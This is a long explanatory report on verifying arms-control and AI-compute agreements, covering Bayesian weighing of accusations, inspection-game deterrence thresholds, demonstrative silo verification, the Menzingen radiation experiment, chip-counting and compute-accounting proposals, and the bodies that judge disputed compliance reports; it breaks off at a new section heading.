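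Silence from the hostile neighbour is more informative. It has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.2, which lowers the probability from 20% to 6%. For similar reasons, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. For example, the United States found that Russia had not greatly exceeded the New START limits, even though it was publicly accusing Russia of violating the treaty in other ways.

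The preface to Krass's *Verification* (1985) observes that arguments about verification often conceal a disagreement over whether arms control is desirable at all. Officials have a reason to find a picture conclusive if they want to leave a treaty and ambiguous if they want to save it.

Genuine pictures don't completely solve the problem, because the accuser chooses which ones to publish. Suppose that analysts search 200 sites and that an innocent site has a 1% chance of looking like a hidden missile base. If all 200 sites are innocent, the chance that at least one looks like a base is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The most suspicious picture is then very weak evidence that the country has a hidden base, since the accuser would probably have found one like it even if no base existed. The picture would be much stronger evidence if the accuser had named the site before looking. Outsiders can also ask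 how many sites the analysts searched.

Accusers also refuse requests for evidence. The United States never published the flight data behind its accusation about the 9M729. An honest accuser may withhold evidence to protect a spy or a secret sensor, so a refusal is only a weak sign that the accusation is false. Morić and Korda point out that governments can share commercial satellite images without revealing what their own satellites can do. When such images would support the accusation, the accuser has a much weaker excuse for publishing nothing.

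### Several reports from one source

An observer can multiply the ratios of independent reports. Three such reports with a ratio of 6 each have a combined ratio of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, which raises a probability of 20% to 98%. If all three repeat what one defector said, they count as a single report with a ratio of 6, which raises the probability only to 60%. A newspaper, a foreign ministry and a research group may each describe the claim as their own finding, so the observer has to ask where each of them got it.

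Sources can also be partly independent, for example when several analysts study the same picture. Suppose each analyst always recognises a real violation. If the country is innocent, there is a 10% chance that the picture is misleading, perhaps because it shows the wrong place, and then every analyst will wrongly report a violation. If the picture is sound, each analyst has a separate 5% chance of wrongly reporting one. One analyst's report raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 63%, and a second analyst's agreement raises it to 71%. A hundred more would leave it at 71%, because none of them can correct an error in the picture, so a second picture from another satellite would help far more.

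Old conclusions can be mistaken for new evidence in the same way. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, these conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption. Because the three estimates shared one presumption, together they were not much better evidence than a single estimate. Analysts knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. That was a fair reason not to treat the lack of evidence as proof of innocence, but it could not justify greater confidence that Iraq was pursuing weapons, since analysts are never more likely to find nothing when there is something to find than when there isn't.

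### How constant disputes weaken deterrence

Persuading observers matters partly because a government that expects no consequences has little reason to fear detection by satellite. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who still expected to come out ahead. He considered how world opinion and the injured country's politics might react, and what military steps that country might take to restore its position or go further. In a 1961 article quoted by The Foreign Service Journal (2009), he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough". Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called his question the fundamental one about compliance.

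A simple formula expresses the idea. Let G be what a state gains from cheating if it goes unpunished, P what it loses if it is punished, and q the chance of punishment. On average, cheating brings

(1 − q)G − qP

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when q is greater than G/(G + P). A state is punished only if others detect the violation and then act on it, so the condition for deterrence is

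chance of detection × chance that detection leads to punishment > G/(G + P)

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 3 and P is 7, so the threshold is 0.3. If satellites detect 60% of violations and 80% of detections lead to punishment, the product is 0.48 and the state is deterred. Now suppose the state disputes every accusation so persistently that other governments act on only 40% of detections. The product falls to 0.24, and the state expects to gain from cheating even though satellites still detect 60% of violations. Satellites would have to detect more than 75% of violations to restore deterrence. If other governments acted on only a quarter of detections, even detecting every violation would not be enough.

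False accusations do a different kind of damage, because they make obeying the rules less worthwhile. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a case in which detection always leads to punishment, and then adds false alarms. If an innocent state suffers a false alarm with probability α and each one costs it F, the condition becomes

q > (G + αF)/(G + P)

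With F at 5, a false-alarm rate of 20% raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4. A rate of 40% raises it to 0.5, so the 0.48 that deterred the state before is no longer enough. Accusing a rival whether or not it complies therefore weakens its reason to comply, as well as the accuser's credibility. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but acknowledge that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain.

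The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting what a government will do. Nobody can measure G and P for a secret missile programme, and a government's leaders may value the weapons very differently from the country as a whole. But the formula does show why a government might deny a violation that everybody can see, since a denial can work without fully convincing anyone if it gives enough other governments a reason to wait.

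### Inspection games

Avenhaus's formulas belong to the theory of inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources checking a party that may want to cheat. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the field to work by Dresher (1962) and Kuhn (1963), prompted by the need to monitor Cold War arms agreements.

Avenhaus's simplest example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. Checking tickets would waste money if every passenger paid, but fewer passengers would pay if nobody checked. The result is a mixed equilibrium, in which inspectors check some passengers at random and some passengers travel without paying. Paying and not paying cost a passenger the same on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, which is 5% for a €3 fare and a €60 fine. This is the deterrence threshold again, since a fare dodger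 saves €3 if nobody checks and loses an extra €57 if somebody does.

The actual rate of ticket checks in Munich was close to the model's figure. But the model also predicts that fines will cover the cost of the inspectors, and the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare dodgers recognise inspectors before being checked. An operator who knows when a satellite will pass overhead has the same advantage.

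A fixed number of visits can be a weakness, as Dresher's game shows. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it as a game in which the inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the state can count the visits. Take one inspection and two periods, with G still 3 and P still 7. The state can cheat safely in the second period if the inspector comes in the first, or in the first period if the inspector always waits for the second. Choosing at random helps, but even when the inspector comes in the first period with the best probability, 3/13, the state can still expect to gain 9/13 by cheating.

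If the inspector instead had an independent 31% chance of visiting in each period, the state would expect to lose by cheating in either one. The inspector would average only 0.62 visits, fewer than under the fixed quota, but the state could never conclude that the inspections were over. The inspector would sometimes have to visit twice, so a treaty with a strict annual limit rules this method out. A large annual quota reduces the problem until the last few visits.

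The inspector must also keep checking when everything seems to be in order. This is hard because checks on an honest state produce only costs and false alarms, which tempts the inspector to stop. Game theorists propose inspector leadership, in which the inspector commits in advance to a public procedure, which gives the chance of a visit, for example, but not the date. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) extend this idea to inspections over time in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. They show that, under certain assumptions, inspector leadership leads the inspected state to comply even if some false alarms are unavoidable, and they note that various international safeguards systems already work this way.

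Governments that accuse each other from outside are rarely bound like this. They can wait until they have seen a picture to decide whether it shows a violation and whether to respond. A government could get some of the benefit of being bound by stating beforehand which observations it would treat as a violation and how it would respond. The accused state could still dispute the pictures, but it would find it harder to claim that the accuser invented the rule afterwards.

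## How an accused state can show what it has

An accused government with nothing to hide can uncover its weapons while a satellite passes, let inspectors into sites it has declared, or accept visits to places its accuser picks. If the accusation is about AI, the government can also let others install equipment that checks what its chips are computing. The more intrusive methods settle more questions but put more of the government's secrets at risk.

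### Opening silos and marking launchers

The least intrusive methods are the cooperative technical means that Morić and Korda propose. The verifying country chooses a missile silo and a time, and the host opens the silo door while a satellite is overhead. Submarine crews could likewise open their hatches in port. The satellite image should show whether that launcher contains a missile. Since it is hard to see into a silo from orbit, the host could light the inside, paint the missile's cover a distinctive colour, or put a radar reflector in an empty silo. A dummy could still deceive observers, and the image is out of date once the host closes the door.

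Codes painted on bombers and mobile launchers would also help observers determine whether two pictures show two vehicles or the same one twice. Radar satellites would find and count the bombers at a base, and a sharper optical satellite would read the codes. Each code would match an entry in a confidential database giving the bomber's type, home base and history. If observers saw the same code at bases 2,000 kilometres apart within an hour, they would know that two aircraft were carrying it. For truck-mounted launchers, Morić and Korda also suggest simpler marks that the host could remove when a launcher goes on patrol. These marks would let observers count the launchers on a base but not tell them apart. A launcher that the host never marks or shows would stay uncounted.

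The other side would choose a missile, and the host would take off its nose cone so that a satellite could photograph the re-entry vehicles. Counting them would give only an upper limit on the number of warheads, but the method might avoid an old dispute over covers. New START let the host cover the re-entry vehicles, and Russian inspectors were unhappy about the hard covers on American Trident missiles because they suspected that a missile might carry more than eight warheads. Morić and Korda think the host could leave the re-entry vehicles uncovered, because a satellite a few hundred kilometres up can't make out design details. The US government has already published much clearer photographs of its own.

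The host could also surface the roads around a warhead store with compacted sand, which would show tire tracks, or lay metal chains across them, which a passing truck would move into a new pattern. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would slow any removal of warheads and make it easier to detect, because moving the blocks would require heavy machinery that satellites can see. These measures could show that a truck had come or gone, but not whether it carried a warhead. The host would therefore have to announce legitimate trips so that observers could identify any others.

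### Proving compliance without a treaty

These measures assume that the two sides have agreed on a procedure. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) describe "demonstrative verification", in which a state could prove its compliance on its own. The state would make a clear promise, publish a procedure for checking it, and rely on satellites and other tools that anybody can use. The procedure is meant to work even if the accuser refuses to take part, as the United States did when Russia displayed its 9M729 missile canister.

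Their main example is a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It would proceed in four steps:

1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret, numbered list of 200 empty silos and publishes a hash of each entry, so that it cannot change the list later without being noticed.
3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks two entries. This could be the EuroMillions lottery or a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake signals. The state reveals the two entries, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
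4. A random number picks one of the two silos, and the state shows that it is empty.

With only 300 possible names, an outsider could hash each one and look for matches. The state can prevent this by adding a secret random number to every entry:

published value = Hash(entry number, silo name, secret random number)

Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles. Only 150 silos are then empty, so 50 of the 200 entries must be false. If the false entries name loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25% chance of picking one, and ten demonstrations over five years have a 94% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The state could also load extra missiles after each demonstration and remove them before the next. Patton and Podvig consider this implausible, because 50 extra missiles would require 100 loading and unloading operations every six months.

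The procedure is much weaker if the false entries are duplicates of silos that really are empty. The state reveals two entries each time to guard against this, but Patton and Podvig concede that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. A list of 200 entries contains 19,900 possible pairs, and with 50 duplicates only 50 of those pairs match, so each draw has a 0.25% chance of exposing a duplicate. Over ten years, 20 draws have about a 5% chance. If the state had to keep one list for all ten years, observers could compare all the entries revealed so far, and the chance would rise to about 80%. Patton and Podvig instead let the state make a new list whenever it needs to move missiles.

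A shorter interval between the draw and the demonstration would also be safer. Patton and Podvig would draw the silo one day before the demonstration, which they say guarantees that nobody can remove a missile in between. But they estimate that removing the front section with the warheads takes several hours and removing the missile takes several more, so a crew might manage both in a day. They also expect the procedure to reveal only 20 empty silos in ten years, but with two entries per draw it would reveal up to 40. Revealing 40 would still be a modest concession for a state with 300 silos.

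The state could show that the chosen silo is empty by leaving its cover open long enough for several satellites to photograph it. Observers would not need to see inside, because missiles, and especially warheads, need a controlled environment, and a government is very unlikely to leave them exposed to the weather. The state could also livestream a crew's journey from a recognisable building to the silo, filmed without a break. The crew would leave a hand-painted pattern beside the silo for satellites to find later. The pattern would confirm where the crew went, but viewers would still depend on the film for evidence of what is inside the silo.

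Patton and Podvig suggest a simpler demonstration for a crisis. A state could place barriers outside its warhead bunkers to show that it was not taking weapons out. Metal reflectors on the barriers might let radar satellites detect a shift of a few millimetres, though it is uncertain whether they could tell if a small object had been moved and put back. Patton and Podvig propose a field test of this. Undisturbed barriers would show that nobody had used the bunker doors since the barriers went up, but not what was inside the bunkers or whether the state had other warheads elsewhere.

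The more open a state already is, the less outsiders need such demonstrations. In 1991 and 1992, the United States and Russia each pledged to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, with no arrangements for checking. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States did so, because outsiders can follow its military planning and purchases. They think Russia probably did too, but they are much less confident.

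### The Menzingen experiment

An inspector can check directly whether a building contains nuclear weapons, but proving that it contains none is harder than it sounds. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes a rehearsal that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research organised with the Swiss army and several partners. On 8 March 2023, six people acting as inspectors visited a former air-defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland, where six others played the hosts and six observed. The inspectors were checking compliance with an imaginary treaty that required both sides to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near missiles and aircraft.

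Under the model rules, the hosts give the inspectors a site plan that marks every building able to hold nuclear weapons. The inspectors check the plan, choose buildings to enter, and select up to three objects to examine more closely. The hosts may cover sensitive objects first. They may also refuse entry to a building they have marked as unsuitable for weapons, but the inspectors can then photograph and measure it from outside and refer the matter to a joint commission.

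Some containers are too sensitive to open, so the experiment tested two ways of checking them by radiation. A team from Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government laboratory, placed radioactive material in two of four bunkers. In the first test, the inspectors looked for neutrons, which plutonium gives off. They began by counting neutrons outside the bunkers for 150 seconds to measure the background, B, and then set the alarm level at

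R = B + 4√B

Random counts around an average of B typically vary by about √B, so a harmless object should almost never exceed the alarm level, R. B was 13, which put R at 28. The container with the source gave 4,485 counts. The empty one gave 45, so the inspectors had to record an anomaly there too. After the team removed all the sources, the same bunker gave only 1.5 counts, so neutrons had almost certainly leaked in from the bunker next door.

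The second test measured gamma rays, which are better for detecting uranium. A container holding about 800 grams of depleted uranium gave 1,744 counts above the background, against a limit of 52. The other container was empty and passed, but it was nearly a second false alarm, with a reading of 130 against a limit of 146 in the range used for plutonium.

The inspectors detected both sources but wrongly failed one of the two empty containers. Four containers are too few to establish an error rate, and the test was fairly easy because the two with sources had almost no shielding. The false alarm is more instructive because it would have left an innocent host with a formal anomaly on its record. The inspectors could have avoided it by measuring the background inside the bunker with the container outside, but they could not move the containers. A treaty could give them that right, but it would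 also need safeguards against a host that interferes with the background measurement.

### A challenge inspection from request to report

At Menzingen, the inspected side had declared the site beforehand. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, even at an undeclared site, and the other member has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors.

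| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The accuser names the place and explains its concern to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council |
| Within 12 hours | The Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive | The director-general passes the request to the accused state |
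| Up to 12 hours after they arrive in the country | The host starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| Up to 36 hours after arrival | The inspectors reach the edge of the site |
| Up to 108 hours after arrival | The host lets them in |
| The next 84 hours | They inspect the site, for longer only if the host agrees |
| Up to 30 days after the inspection | They submit their final report |

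If inspectors give the minimum notice, a host can keep them outside the site for five days after it learns of the request. It might use that time to remove some evidence, but the inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site and take air and soil samples along its edge. Traces of chemical weapons are also hard to clean up completely.

Inside the site, the rules for managed access let the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It can limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, or ask the inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If the host keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the place is not being used for chemical weapons. For example, a navy that keeps secret sonar equipment in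 a suspected laboratory could cover the equipment and let an inspector wipe the walls and benches for traces of nerve agent.

No member state has requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW has only practised them in exercises. States probably hold back for several reasons. An accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a secret sensor. The accused state can demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can present the result as proof of its innocence, and the Council can consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Governments also have gentler options, such as asking for clarification. In Syria, where the accusations were mostly about the use of chemical weapons, the OPCW investigated through special missions instead.

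The procedure may have been useful even though no government has requested a visit, since the threat of one may have deterred some violations. But every year without a request makes a first request look more hostile, which gives governments another reason not to make it.

### Counting chips

AI data centers have no such inspections, though the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would introduce them. A government could most simply answer an accusation about compute by declaring the serial number and location of every AI chip it has. Inspectors would count the chips and compare a random sample with the list.

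The security cameras that Scher and Thiergart suggest for the time between visits would need to be tamper-evident, with a sealed housing and a digital signature on each picture. If a seal were broken or an hour of footage were missing, the inspectors would know to count the chips again, though not what had happened.

A correct count does not show that the list is complete. To test that, inspectors would need sales records from the chip makers. If the records showed that a country had received a million chips, and its government could account for 900,000 in use and 40,000 scrapped, 60,000 would be unaccounted for. In China, smuggling makes even the number of chips received uncertain. A full Chinese declaration would have to include chips that reached the country in breach of American law, so Beijing would probably want a promise that Washington would not use the list to punish the buyers.

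Visits to suspect sites would work better for large data centers than for small ones. A host could not remove 10,000 chips, with their racks, cables and cooling pipes, in five days without leaving obvious traces. But the draft treaty's limit outside monitored sites is 16 H100s, which usually fit in two servers. A host could move those in a van, and chips, unlike nerve agent, leave no residue for inspectors to find.

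### Checking what the chips compute

Even a complete list of chips does not show how they are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of evidence about how thousands of chips are used over several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips keep a protected log of their work | The states may not trust the chip's supplier |
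| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Analysts check whether the declared work explains the power used | The analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Only a few loyal people may know |
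| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Other states collect their own evidence | Third parties can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues argue that each of the six layers, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. The layers are probably less independent than that suggests. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would both fail if everyone who knew about a violation stayed loyal, and taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data.

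One way to use these measurements is to account for the chips' time, much as an auditor accounts for money:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours of confirmed work

A data center with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95% of this, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. The draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. A run of that size would take about 690,000 chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is about 40% of an H100's maximum speed. If the 5% gap continued, the unexplained time would be enough for such a run after two months, though not after one.

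Inspectors could check the declared computations by rerunning randomly chosen parts and comparing the results. But the host would not want a rival to see its AI models, and the rival would not trust the host's computers to do the checking. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data center that both sides have inspected and accept as secure. Special equipment at the host's sites would record what the chips did, and the shared data center would test those records without exposing their contents. Scher and Thiergart consider such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

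Another method needs no access to the host's code. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip answering customers' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a very slow one to the outside. The group could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment, plus inspectors to check the cables.

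### When these methods could be ready

| | Possible now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip counts, cameras and site visits | Most other methods need years of research, but one type of add-on security processor could be designed and tested in under two years |
| Baker and colleagues | Some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | States could get around chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress |
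| Harack and colleagues | Checking agreements to pool AI resources | Rules on data center computing could be verifiable after five years of serious effort, but rules on AI weapons only to a limited extent |

All three reports say that people can do useful work now and that the hardware isn't ready. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each worked on two of the three reports. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested, so any timetable is partly a guess.

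The reports differ on which sites need monitoring. Baker and colleagues focus on large-scale computing so that smaller users can be left alone. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that many small data centers could train one model together almost as efficiently as a large one. Scher and Thiergart warn that a group of 5,000 chips might take part in a forbidden run. If small sites can contribute in these ways, inspectors will have to cover far more buildings, including many with no connection to advanced AI.

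### Spying, military sites and undeclared sites

A device that reads the traffic between a rival's chips would also be very useful for spying. Baker and colleagues reply that both sides would examine the device beforehand and strictly limit what it could do. The examination helps only if it can find a well-hidden flaw, and they list checking a finished chip against its published design as an unsolved problem. For now, an inspected state worried about espionage has good reason to prefer chip counts and slow connections, which reveal much less.

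Governments may also want to exempt military sites, but then they could move forbidden work there. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption and relies on managed access. But the American law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the Convention does not give. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might have to cover even secret uses of AI by armies and intelligence agencies. They believe privacy-preserving checks could make this workable in data centers. They are much more pessimistic about weapons with AI on board, because an inspector would have to examine the software that the owner most wants to protect. A government can reduce the problem by keeping its AI data centers away from sensitive military sites.

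The hardest objection to answer is that a guilty state will not declare the site that matters. Podvig points out that the INF and START treaties had no challenge inspections, and that neither side tried to hide facilities that were subject to inspection. This is encouraging, though a successfully hidden site would not appear in the record. Morić and Korda add that a secret warhead stockpile would have to be large to be worth having, and that a large one needs guards, fences and bunkers that analysts can recognise in satellite images. This is less reassuring for chips, which need no special bunker. Whistleblowers and sales records are probably a better protection against hidden chips than any inspection of declared sites.

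### What is left when a state refuses

Even the least intrusive of these methods needs the host to open a door or paint a number. If it refuses, the accuser still has its satellites and intelligence sources. Baker and colleagues suggest that, of the six verification layers for AI, only national intelligence may be feasible without cooperation. Harack and colleagues think such methods can reveal broadly what another state is doing, including its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably reveal what it is computing.

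However, some useful evidence is in other countries, and inspectors can get it without the accused government's consent. Chip makers can supply sales records, and cloud companies abroad can identify their customers. Inspectors can also count chips in Malaysia if Malaysia agrees, even if the accused government blocks visits at home.

A state can also consent in advance by joining a treaty that makes refusing an inspection a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that other states could also presume that a state which refuses has broken the treaty's main rule. That would be unfair to an innocent government protecting other secrets, unless the treaty offered it a safe way to comply, as managed access is supposed to do. Such a treaty also binds only the states that join it. North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so no other state can demand a challenge inspection there.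 China would not break any agreement on AI by turning inspectors away from a data center, but the United States could respond by restricting what it sells to China, as it does when a government blocks an end-use check.

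## Who judges a disputed report, and what can be done before it is settled

No international body can make a powerful state accept that it has broken an arms agreement. Governments have tried using private commissions, technical agencies, UN panels and courts to judge disputes. Someone can block the result in every case, and the arrangements differ mainly in who can do so. A government weighing a disputed report therefore often has to act before anyone has ruled on it.

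| Design | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it | Who can block the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private commission, as under SALT and New START | Each party | The parties, by agreement | Either party |
| Technical agency, such as the IAEA or the OPCW | The agency's inspectors | A board of member states, by vote | The host, by refusing entry, or enough board members voting together |
| UN panel | Experts working for the UN | The experts judge the facts, and the Security Council decides what follows | Any of the Council's five permanent members |
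| Court | The parties, and sometimes the court's own experts | Judges | A state that has not accepted the court's jurisdiction |

### Commissions of the parties

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about the ABM Treaty and the first SALT agreement. It met in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. It had no outside judge, so it could settle a question only if both sides agreed on the answer.

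The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes settled such disputes in private. In 1973 the United States asked about new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the two countries' arms agreement if they were for missiles, because it banned new launchers. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centres, and the United States agreed after watching them for about four years. The Soviet Union also complained about shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during construction work, and the United States eventually made them smaller. Privacy probably helped, because neither government had to back down in public.

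The commission was much less useful for the radar near Krasnoyarsk. American officials raised it there and got the same answer that Moscow gave in public. Such a commission can clear up a misunderstanding, but a party that is lying can keep the dispute unresolved by repeating its claims or refusing to meet. Russia called off a session of New START's commission in November 2022, three months before it suspended the treaty.

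### Agencies with a political board

The IAEA's inspectors collect their own evidence, and its 35-member Board of Governors votes on whether a state has broken its obligations. No member has a veto. In June 2011 the board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach over the reactor at Dair Alzour, even though Russia and China voted against. In a commission of the parties, Syria alone could have blocked the finding.

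The agency still depends on the host state for access. According to SIPRI, in 1985 a state could reject individual inspectors or complain that they were visiting certain facilities too often, and the agency needed its permission for investigations beyond routine inspections. If the state refused, the agency could go to arbitration, which might be slow, or report the refusal and suspend the state's membership and assistance. One former inspector said he had to prepare himself to ignore signs of secret activity in the building next door. Inspectors can now visit more places under an additional protocol that the agency adopted in 1997, but only in states that choose to join it.

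A board of governments also votes partly on politics. Half of the 34 states that took part in the vote on Syria did not support the finding, but inspectors found the reactor's fuel 15 years later. The board cannot impose sanctions that bind every country. It can report a state to the Security Council, but when it reported Syria, the Council took no action.

### Two investigations that Russia ended

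In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. OPCW investigators could already determine whether somebody had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the new body was supposed to identify who. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. On 26 October 2017 it blamed the government for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

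Russia had vetoed an extension of the mechanism two days earlier, saying the Council should wait for the report. It vetoed two more attempts to extend it on 16 and 17 November, and the mandate ran out. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, had taken no samples at the air base from which the aircraft allegedly flew, and relied too much on material from the government's opponents. A Russian draft that would have kept the mechanism but made it investigate the attack again received four votes.

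Critics reasonably objected that the investigators had not visited the town, although they had stayed away because it was dangerous. This only slightly weakens the chemical evidence, because samples that the Syrian government itself supplied contained sarin with impurities that matched the government's old stockpile.

In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own team for identifying attackers. Since 2020 this team has blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including the one on Douma in 2018. Russia calls the team illegal, arguing that only the Security Council may assign blame. The argument has some basis, because the Convention doesn't expressly give the OPCW this task, but a large majority of those voting rejected it. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a far milder penalty than the Council could impose.

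From 2009 a panel of seven, later eight, experts reported to the Security Council on how North Korea was evading UN sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, China abstained, and the other 13 members voted in favour. Russia's ambassador said that the panel now repeated biased Western information and analysed newspaper headlines and poor-quality images. Russia also wanted an expiry date for the sanctions, which had none.

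Russia also had a more direct interest. The panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was sending weapons to Russia. In April, shortly before the mandate ended, experts from the panel examined missile debris in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv and concluded that it came from a North Korean ballistic missile.

Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. No veto can stop the team, but it has no UN mandate, and all its members are American allies or close partners. The UN panel it replaced had a Russian and a Chinese expert, so governments that distrust Washington took the panel's agreed findings seriously. Russia's complaint about one-sidedness therefore applies more to the new team than to the panel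 Russia abolished.

### Courts and the mines in the Corfu Channel

A court can rule against a state without needing its vote, but only if the state has consented to the court's jurisdiction. Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates failed for lack of that consent. The great powers have shown little sign of relaxing the requirement. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), issued by the three presidents in Shenzhen and published by Xinhua, calls state consent and the immunity of officials "of paramount importance" and says that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. That court tries individuals, so the statement about it does not affect a dispute between states about missiles, but it does suggest that none of the three countries will soon let a judge examine its own conduct.

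When a court does have jurisdiction, it needs a way to deal with evidence that only the accused state can reach. The leading example is the Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice but could not prove who had laid the mines, and Albania denied knowing about them.

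In its judgment of April 1949 the court reasoned as follows:

1. A state does not necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory. Control alone proves nothing and does not shift the burden of proof to the accused.
2. Control does, however, often prevent the victim from getting direct proof. The court therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".
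3. These inferences must still leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had objected to foreign ships passing through. Naval experts appointed by the court went to the Albanian coast, tested what a lookout could see at night, and concluded that lookouts there would have noticed the minelaying. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody.

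This is milder than an adverse inference in the strict sense, in which a judge concludes that a party is withholding evidence because the evidence would hurt its case. The court could have drawn one against Britain, which refused on grounds of secrecy to hand over some naval orders, but it instead judged the British ships by what they had done. That offers some reassurance to a state with military secrets, whether it is the accuser or the accused.

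If a state kept inspectors out of a disputed data center, the Corfu rule would let an accuser rely on indirect evidence such as cooling equipment, power lines and sales records. But the evidence would have to rule out innocent explanations, which satellite pictures alone rarely do.

The court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy swept the channel for mines without permission three weeks after the explosions. Britain argued that it needed to secure the evidence. The judges used what the sweep had found but rejected that justification. They were probably right to worry about it, since a strong state could use the same excuse to enter almost any weak one.

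Albania left the compensation unpaid for more than 40 years. A state that wins at the court can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but any permanent member can veto the request. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with a judgment that Nicaragua had won against it.

### The satellite agency that France proposed

Governments that cannot agree on a judge might still agree on the evidence. In 1978, France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency at a special session of the UN General Assembly. Any group of states could have asked it to monitor an arms control or non-aggression agreement.

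According to SIPRI, a UN study published in 1983 found that the agency was technically feasible and that nothing in international law forbade it. The agency could begin by analysing pictures from satellites owned by others, then build its own receiving stations, and finally launch its own satellites. It would cost more than any earlier international technical project, but less than 1% of what the world spent on arms each year.

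The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the proposed agency, for almost the same stated reason. They said that each treaty needs its own verification measures, so it made no sense to build an agency before the treaties existed. This objection has some merit, because a satellite that can count silos may be no use for verifying a ban on chemical weapons. But many treaties would need satellite images, and SIPRI attributes the objections to the two governments' reluctance to give up their dominance in space. In 1982 the Soviet Union's allies voted as a bloc against even requesting another report.

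Without the superpowers, smaller countries would have had to supply the money and skills. They also had few experts in satellite pictures to recruit, because those experts mostly worked for military intelligence services. Seismologists, by contrast, had worked together across borders for decades.

Better funding would not have settled whether the agency should interpret its pictures. If it sent out only raw pictures, nobody could accuse its analysts of bias, but countries without analysts of their own could not use them. Interpreting the pictures would make the agency a judge and draw it into disputes. The UN group preferred factual reports. Where the agency's own teams disagreed, it suggested sending members more than one analysis, together with the data.

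Western Europe later built a smaller version, a satellite centre near Madrid that opened in the early 1990s and became an EU agency in 2002. It analyses satellite images for European governments rather than for all countries.

### Sending everyone the same data

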